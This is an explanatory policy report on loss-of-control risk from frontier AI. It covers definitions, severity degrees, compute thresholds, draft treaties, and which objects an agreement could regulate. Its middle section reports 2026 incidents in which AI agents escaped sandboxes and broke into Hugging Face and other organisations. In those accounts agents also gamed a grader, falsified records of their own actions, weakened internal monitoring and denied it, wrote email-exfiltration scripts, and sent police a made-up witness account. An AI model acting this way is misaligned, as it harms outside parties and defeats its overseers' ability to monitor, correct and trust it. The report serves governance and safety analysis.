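# Which regulated objects bear on loss-of-control risk from frontier AI

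## What does losing control of an AI system mean, and what could an agreement regulate to prevent it?

AI researchers, and recently lawmakers, use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, whether temporarily or permanently. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised similar concerns in the middle of the twentieth century, and the term entered the law in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) must identify, respond to and report. The European Union includes it among the systemic risks that developers must assess. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, give both examples in a study of what the term means.

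An international agreement on loss-of-control risk would need regulated objects, meaning the things to which its rules attach obligations. Loss of control cannot itself be one, because nobody can inspect an event that has not happened. Arms-control treaties avoid this problem by counting warheads, launchers and enrichment plants. For AI, the possible regulated objects are chips, the facilities that house them, training runs, finished models, the access that people give to AI agents, developers' use of their own systems, and the developers themselves. Some of these bear more directly on the risk than others.

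### From a chip to an action

Companies first train a frontier AI model on specialised chips in data centres. They feed the model large amounts of text, images and code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers when its predictions are wrong. Training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are in effect single additions or multiplications.

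Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, so the theft or publication of weights is very hard to undo. Running the trained model to produce outputs or actions is called inference, and one copy needs far fewer chips than training did.

A model on its own returns text or images. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, and gives it a multi-step task. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. The path to such an agent runs from chip to facility, training run, weights, inference and finally an agent that acts in the world.

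### Five definitions

Researchers and governments have not settled on one definition, and the differences among five that are in circulation would change what an agreement covers.

Two definitions come from law and lawmaking, and both are broad. In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), loss of control means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines it as a scenario in which an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, departs from its operators' rules, alters rules or safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that its operators did not intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The word "otherwise"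 makes it unclear whether harm to humanity is a condition for the whole list or only for the last item. If it applies only to the last item, any case of an AI system operating beyond its intended scope would count as loss of control.

Scientists who write for policymakers tend to define loss of control more strictly. In the International AI Safety Report, as Stix and colleagues quote it, the term means that one or more general-purpose systems are running beyond the control of any person or body, and that people have "no clear path to regaining control". The signatories of a 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai also meant systems outside anyone's control, but added that such systems pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The United Nations panel treats loss of control as a matter of degree, saying that the risk of losing control of one or more agents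 grows significantly as people grant systems more agency.

Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether it still counts if people can recover control. Stix and colleagues discuss a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database although its user had told it to change nothing. Nobody could reliably direct the system at that moment, so the EU wording, read literally, would count the episode as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report's wording would not, since people regained control easily. But the report's phrase "no clear path" is ambiguous, because it might or might not cover a case where people could regain control only with extreme difficulty and at great cost.

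Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading of the EU text for two reasons. They found no worked-out scenario in the research literature with an outcome that small, and the EU treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which by its own criteria has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. The second argument is stronger. People who write scenarios seldom bother with small mishaps, so their scenarios are weak evidence about what "loss of control" covers.

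None of the five wordings requires superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability. Stix and colleagues found other writers who expect loss of control once systems become more intelligent than humans, and some who tie it explicitly to artificial superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Writers also differ in whether they refer to control or oversight. Oversight can fail before control does, since an agent may run unwatched for a month and still stop when somebody shuts it down.

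From here on the term has the broad sense of the opening paragraph. Where severity matters, one of three degrees goes with it.

### Three degrees, and how Apollo Research arrived at them

In the mildest degree, which Stix and colleagues call deviation, a system does something its users did not want, but the harm is limited and easy to contain. The wiped database is an example, as is a shopping agent that bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the standard example.

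They reached these degrees by reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. A passage counted as a scenario if it described in detail how events led to an outcome, or argued closely how an AI system could cause one. It also had to fit at least one of four published definitions, including the EU's and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's. Of the 40 scenarios left, the team kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to put a dollar figure on the outcome, using either an existing estimate of a similar disaster or their own rough calculation. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

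The team plotted the twelve scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Both scales are logarithmic and run from 0 to 100. An outcome that costs *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so 100 stands for $550 trillion. For the line between deviation and bounded loss of control, the team used the US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, which was a cost of $1 billion. That is about $1.4 billion after inflation, or 62 on the scale. The least costly of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. The upper line is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight scenarios fall between the two lines, and the four extinction scenarios lie beyond the upper one.

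The precision is partly illusory because Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence. They used the same dollar estimate on both axes, so the plot really has one dimension. They also concede that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to price. They left out gradual human disempowerment, in which people slowly hand over decisions to AI, because its cost was too uncertain to estimate. The ordering still holds despite these problems, as does the finding that most concrete writing on the subject concerns disasters that people could eventually contain.

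Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict forms. They also acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and that the moment control was lost may be impossible to identify until the damage appears.

### How control could be lost

Control fails when four conditions meet.

1. A developer has trained a model that is capable enough. The relevant abilities include carrying a long task through, writing and running code, finding weaknesses in software, and producing accounts of its own work that mislead a reader. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

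2. The system works towards something its makers did not intend, or it breaks. Researchers call a model misaligned when training has left it with the wrong goal, "goal" being shorthand for the outcome towards which its behaviour tends. An agent that has practised only on levels where a coin lies in the same corner may learn to head for the corner, and go on doing so after someone moves the coin. Stix and colleagues add pure malfunctions, faults with no wrong goal behind them, and expect some of these to occur even if somebody solves the alignment problem.

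3. The system has the means to act, or can get them: a network connection, login credentials, money, authority to change files. A misaligned model without any of these is a bad adviser.

4. The people in charge notice too late, or notice and cannot stop it. Some models now distinguish tests from real use, so good conduct under test proves less than it did. A prompt overseer may still fail if copies of the weights are running elsewhere, or if a hospital or a power grid has come to depend on the system.

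*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes two routes by which these conditions can come together, based on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI. In the first, an agent escapes the environment it started in and acquires resources by itself, which requires abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the second, an agent that an institution deployed legitimately keeps optimising past the limits its operators had in mind, which requires no new abilities. The paper's example of the second is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours.

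The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed also said the fourth condition can arise without any evasion. As an agent proves useful, its operators check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes something similar inside frontier developers, which increasingly use AI to oversee AI. The humans in charge may struggle to understand or verify the arrangement.

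Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe forms are. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Stix and colleagues consider it highly likely that society will at some point face a threat of bounded or strict loss of control, but their argument is theoretical and they give no probability. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, made a weaker claim when the United Nations (2026) released its report, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of loss of control, but this was shortly before the summer's incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

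### Seven objects and three tests

Each candidate object sits somewhere on the path from chip to action. The obligations below are examples of what an agreement could contain.

| Object | Place on the path | Example obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The start; no model trains or runs without them | Sellers register the buyer and location of each advanced AI chip |
| Facilities | Where chips stand in quantity, for training and for inference | Operators declare data centres above a set size and admit inspectors |
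| Training runs | The making of the model | Developers notify a treaty body before a run that will exceed a set number of FLOP |
| Models | The finished weights, at and after release | Developers assess loss-of-control risk before release |
| Agents' access | The last stage before an action | Deployers give an agent only the permissions its task needs, and keep a working means of interrupting it |
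| Internal use | After training, before release or without any release | Developers assess a model before their own staff put it to work |
| Developers | Every stage, as the organisation that decides on each | Developers report loss-of-control incidents to an authority |

Some of these already exist in national or regional form. California's statute includes incident reporting. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU procedure requires model providers to assess loss of control, among other specified risks, before a release or significant update, and to repeat the process with further safeguards until the risk is acceptable. The companion report to the Singapore agenda includes limited permissions and the ability to interrupt an agent among its ten principles for agents.

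Developers will carry out many of these duties, whatever the regulated object is. The developer is the regulated object only when a duty depends on what kind of company the developer is and would apply even in a year when it trained no models.

The regulated objects bear on different conditions for losing control. Rules on chips, facilities and training runs affect how capable models become, and rules on agents' access affect the means available to them. Rules on internal use and on developers mainly affect oversight. Hardly anything in the table addresses the second condition, an unintended goal or a fault, because inspecting chips or counting FLOP doesn't reveal a model's goals. Model assessment comes closest, since an assessor can test for propensity (what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do), but this evidence is weaker if the model behaves differently under test.

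Three tests, devised for this report rather than taken from a treaty or statute, help to compare the regulated objects. An object *tracks* the risk if ranking systems by it gives roughly the same order as ranking them by risk. It *bounds* the risk if limiting it also limits how likely or how bad a loss of control can be. A rule on the object *reaches* the risk if the rule applies to the dangerous system while the danger is present.

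Drunk driving shows that a regulated object can pass one of the three tests and fail another. Blood alcohol tracks the risk of a crash well, but fuel purchases don't, since a sober lorry driver buys far more fuel than a drunk driver does. A strict fuel ration would still limit the harm, because nobody could drive further than the ration allowed. Testing blood alcohol only at the licence examination would miss most drunk drivers, as hardly anyone turns up to it drunk, whereas a police check on the road at midnight can catch them. An object that fails one test may still be worth regulating because it passes another, as long as nobody assumes it passes both.

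How well regulating each object works depends on which kind of loss of control an agreement is meant to prevent. If the term covers every failure to direct a system reliably, loss of control is already happening with models that companies have finished training. Limits on future training runs cannot affect those models, but governments and companies can still change what agents built on them have access to. The drifting agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe is an example of this broad kind of loss of control.

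If only the strict form of loss of control counts, the emphasis shifts to training, because no system now in use is known to be capable of it. Limits on access would do little against a system able to widen its own access. Stix and colleagues still recommend such limits against both the bounded and strict forms, because researchers have not agreed which capabilities, at what level, would cause either. The same uncertainty also makes it hard to set a threshold on training, but an agreement has to act before a system capable of the strict form exists, and training is what would create one.

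## Where did control fail in the incidents of 2026?

During 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered computer systems without permission. These incidents are the first real failures that can be used to test the seven regulated objects, because each happened at a particular stage of a model's life and with particular access. The best-documented cases happened during training or testing, and none of those involved a customer's agent.

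### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and use weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no open route to the internet. It also ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its commercial products, to measure the models' full capabilities.

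The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on files it could not reach, and the agent tried to break out to get them. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service they used to fetch software. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued until the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

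Agents regained internet access on 8 July. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and that only a few of its staff used, did most of this. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and says it trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards of its commercial version. OpenAI concludes that those safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe.

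The most detailed account of why the agents did this is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for a workaround had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answer, but wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, though Hugging Face's investigators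 thought the agents were after the solutions. On either reading, the agents were pursuing a high score by means that did not show the ability the test was supposed to measure.

METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it lay outside their task. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified some of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

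Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI began its investigation only after an alert on 19 July about its own infrastructure, where agents had also been gaining access. That same day, in a separate test run, another internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator rights on the shared service, and from there it reached part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

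Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) counts the case in what it calls the first series of real incidents of bounded loss of control. The known damage doesn't support this. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the tests, and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says repairs took Hugging Face's security team two weeks. Neither suggests damage anywhere near the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo, set as the lower limit of bounded loss of control. But the agents were hard to contain. The company running them did not notice them for days and then needed most of a week to shut the model down. A scale based only on dollars cannot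 measure that difficulty.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during "capture-the-flag" tests, in which a player breaks into a practice target. The models did not have to defeat a barrier, because the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the tests with it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

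The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. As CyberScoop reported, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted the same signs but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock read 2026. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped. By then it had compromised accounts unrelated to the exercise, according to Hindustan Times. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data and deleted records at a business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that real systems installed. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic called them.

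Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), said the review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents, the earliest in April. The review missed a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Anthropic found this case in August, in another set of runs that had had internet access, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

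Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran two newer models through it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to a live system.

### Other cases from the same year

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but had no way to stop the run automatically, and that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. The harm was small, but the case matters because it happened during training and came after OpenAI had tightened its security in response to the events of July.

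Another OpenAI case became public on 4 September, when outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for such disclosures, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it had received it. The timing matters because the EU's AI Act gives developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

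OpenAI published six cases under its new framework in September, according to Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. It published four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 21 October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

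On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent in training had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent's task called only for a document, according to the German report *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026). The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to make models resist prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions in a text hijack an agent that reads it.

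Anthropic's later findings, reported in October, were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, submitted real forms, or worked around limits on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local governments. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented witness account of a homicide, which never reached investigators because the department's system classified it as spam. Anthropic had often intended the models to have internet access, but failed to control what they did with it.

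The evidence for the remaining cases is thinner. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Reuters report, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, that Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and a BBC report that Meta said its AI hacked another company. They also cite press reports that OpenAI's agents interfered with US government websites and infiltrated an Australian one. They trace all of these incidents to the developers' internal use of their AI.

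### The cases side by side

In the table below, "unknown" means the point is not clear from any of the accounts named above. The degrees follow the scale of Stix and colleagues.

| Case | Model released? | Stage | Access intended | Access it had | Who noticed, and when | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | No, an early version | Evaluation | Simulated target, no internet | Internet and an outside system | Anthropic, August | Deviation |
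| Three organisations, from April | Research model: no. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5: unknown at the time | Evaluation | Simulated targets, no internet | Internet and three organisations' systems | Anthropic, late July | Deviation |
| Hugging Face, July | Main model: no. GPT-5.6 Sol: only with more safeguards | Evaluation | Sandbox with software downloads | Internet and Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Deviation by cost; nearer bounded by difficulty of containment |
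| OpenAI's own systems, July | No, for the two models identified | Evaluation | Sandbox with software downloads | Administrator rights on research systems | OpenAI, 19 July | As for Hugging Face |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Posting on an outside site | OpenAI, date unknown; outside researchers, by 4 September | Deviation |
| US and Australian government sites | Unknown | Internal, per Pistillo and colleagues | Unknown | Government websites | Unknown | Unknown |
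| Google, three companies | Unknown | Internal, per Pistillo and colleagues | Unknown | Three companies' systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Internal, per Pistillo and colleagues | Unknown | One company's systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | No | Training | Restricted network | An outside chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes | Deviation |
| Claude on outside websites, reported October | Mixed | Evaluation and internal use | Often the web, within limits | A server, live forms, restricted data | Anthropic, late September | Deviation |
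| OpenAI's monitoring, reported October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Settings of internal monitoring | Unknown | Deviation |
| Email scripts, reported November | Unknown | Training | Tools to create a document | Unknown; the scripts never ran | OpenAI, date unknown | Deviation |

The entries below are inferences, from the dates and stages above, about whether a treaty rule would have been in force when control failed. They are based on a hypothetical agreement with three of the example obligations from the earlier table of regulated objects: notice of large training runs, assessment before release and a chip register. "Earlier" means the duty had fallen due before the incident and required nothing more at the time. "Chips only" means the register would have listed the hardware that ran the model but required nothing of the people running it.

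| Case | Training threshold | Release rule | Chip registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Earlier | Not yet | Chips only |
| Three organisations, from April | Earlier | Research model: no. Others: unknown | Chips only |
| Hugging Face, July | Earlier, if set low enough to cover GPT-5.6 Sol | Main model: no | Chips only |
| OpenAI's own systems, July | Earlier, if set low enough | No | Chips only |
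| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Yes, if the run was large enough | No | Chips only |
| Claude on outside websites | Earlier | Released models: earlier. Research model: no | Chips only |
| Email scripts | Yes, if the run was large enough | Unknown | Chips only |
| Wiki, government sites, Google, Meta, OpenAI's monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Chips only |

The release rule does worst, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released and no duty tied to release would have applied to it. Assessing a model before release also creates a risk, because it means testing what the model can do with its safeguards off. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations under those conditions. Anthropic, quoted by PBS, defends such tests on the grounds that nobody yet knows what an unreleased model is capable of. That is a good reason to test, but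 a treaty that required the tests without specifying where to run them would add to the risk.

Training is a more relevant object to regulate, mainly because of when it happens rather than its size. The agents that restarted the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. An authority entitled to reports of incidents during training could have received them from 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A notice of the planned FLOP, filed before the run, would not have included these incidents. The two requirements can be combined, as in the EU, where the law singles out certain models and requires their developers to keep reporting incidents.

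### What the developers chose to stop

OpenAI's first shutdowns were narrow and centered on the model. On 20 July it ended ExploitGym and cut the test machines' outgoing network access. By 23 July it had shut down work running on the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it.

Two wider pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference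 with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Press Trust attributed this pause to the training run of 20 September, whereas the Associated Press tied it to agents' activity on US government sites during the summer. California said in its complaint that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

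Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations in July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports this halt and a pause of several weeks for higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In October, Anthropic moved to restrict internet access. ITmedia reported that it would cut the internet connection in all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, describes a narrower restriction on some types of internet access during testing.

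The stops mostly applied to combinations of a capable model and a means of acting. OpenAI's September wording covers every stage from training to use but excludes inference without tools, so a model that only returned text could keep running. Anthropic sorted its training environments by risk, and the reports of that pause don't mention compute. Size was a criterion once, when OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold, and training compute might approximate the "most capable" criterion. Neither company is reported to have switched off chips or left a data centre idle. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, similarly told PBS about Anthropic's case that governing AI is increasingly a matter of which authorities agents hold and which of their actions need approval.

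The companies' choice of what to stop is weak evidence about what a treaty should regulate. A developer can see its own test environments and stop one in an afternoon, which no foreign inspector can do, so its choice reflects what is convenient for the developer. It also has a commercial reason to prefer the smallest stop that looks sufficient. And the companies made these choices after the harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and let the test continue. An agreement based on the September wording would need a way for outsiders to tell whether a pause had happened, and California and OpenAI are now disputing much plainer facts in court.

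The stops do show that developers themselves did not treat a model's release as the start of the danger. OpenAI's August statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), placed the failure in the tests and the research infrastructure around them. The company's remedies included more isolated sandboxes and tighter control of model weights.

### How far the record can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers, and mostly from two of them. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, while it had made 27 cases public. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. OpenAI denies systematic neglect of safety and says that every large developer faces the same risks, according to Inc. Russia. If they do all face the same risks, which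 may well be true, the small number of cases from Google and Meta reflects how much they disclose more than how safe their systems are.

The incidents developers find depend on where they look. Anthropic started with cyber tests that were supposed to have no internet connection and only later examined ordinary tasks and internal use, where it found the milder cases. Hacking dominates the record partly because of that order and partly because the tests ask models to break into things. The developers' reports include almost nothing from customer use, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, as Hindustan Times reported. That is about 340 in a month, many times what the developers disclosed, so the think tank must be using a much lower threshold for what counts as an incident.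 Pistillo and colleagues say that every incident in their series began in internal deployment, a term that may or may not include testing and training. Part of the explanation is that the developers searched their own logs.

Outside checks took place but were limited. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR argues that a thorough inquiry would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. A pilot programme announced in November gives Apollo Research, METR and two other groups some of that access, but Apollo may study only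 models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do. The seven months between the January break-in and its discovery fit that view.

None of the cases was a strict loss of control, and no published account describes an agent that prevented its developer from shutting it down. However, OpenAI overlooked one version of the research model's family, which was still running until 29 July, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI missed it because of a gap in its inventory, not because the model resisted shutdown.

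## Does the risk follow the scale of training?

Laws and draft treaties that single out the most advanced AI mostly do so by training compute. The attack on Hugging Face gives a reason to doubt that choice. The research model that carried out most of the attack would have about the same FLOP count as the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, and that count would not show that OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork.

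### Why regulators count operations

Around 2020, researchers found that the prediction error of language models, called loss, falls in a regular way as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They called these regularities scaling laws. A lower loss on text the model has not seen means better predictions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law from a 2022 paper in which loss is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵, where *C* is training compute. Under this law, ten times the compute reduces loss by about 29 per cent.

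Models usually become more capable as their loss falls, but capability improves less smoothly than loss does. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that the skill appeared abruptly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for near misses. The article argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is how often it crashes.

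Compute is also a practical thing to regulate. Developers cannot train a large model without it, they can estimate the amount before they start, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. The EU relies on such estimates when it requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing its threshold or learning that they will cross it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $100 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

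### The numbers in law and in draft treaties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The same figure appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to be above the European threshold and none known to be above 10²⁶.

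A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on duties but may continue training. Some draft treaties would forbid further training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes regulation above 10²¹ FLOP and a moratorium on developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would review both thresholds at least once a year, because better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to train dangerous systems.

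The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many, which cannot be recalled. The draft would let existing models stay in use but limit their further training to 10²³ FLOP.

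Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Models that cross a threshold would be subject to audits, and government AI safety institutes would examine them at intervals during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, including the risk of loss of control, the responsible state would have to ensure that development pauses. The proposal leaves the value of the threshold to the institutes. In the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the level at which regulation would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Identical thresholds can also represent different amounts of computation, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations while MIRI's draft converts to 16-bit ones.

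### MIRI's argument for a low cap

Scher and colleagues would prefer to cap capability itself, but they settle for capping training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and finding out afterwards may be too late. The cap has to take effect before a dangerous model exists. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control everyone's use of it, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

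Nobody knows at what scale of training a dangerous system would appear, and overshooting that scale could be irreversible, so Scher and colleagues would set the cap where experience gives some reassurance. Models trained with around 10²² FLOP have seemed harmless so far, and the researchers do not expect danger at 10²⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025. The better open models of the time used slightly more than that, with DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

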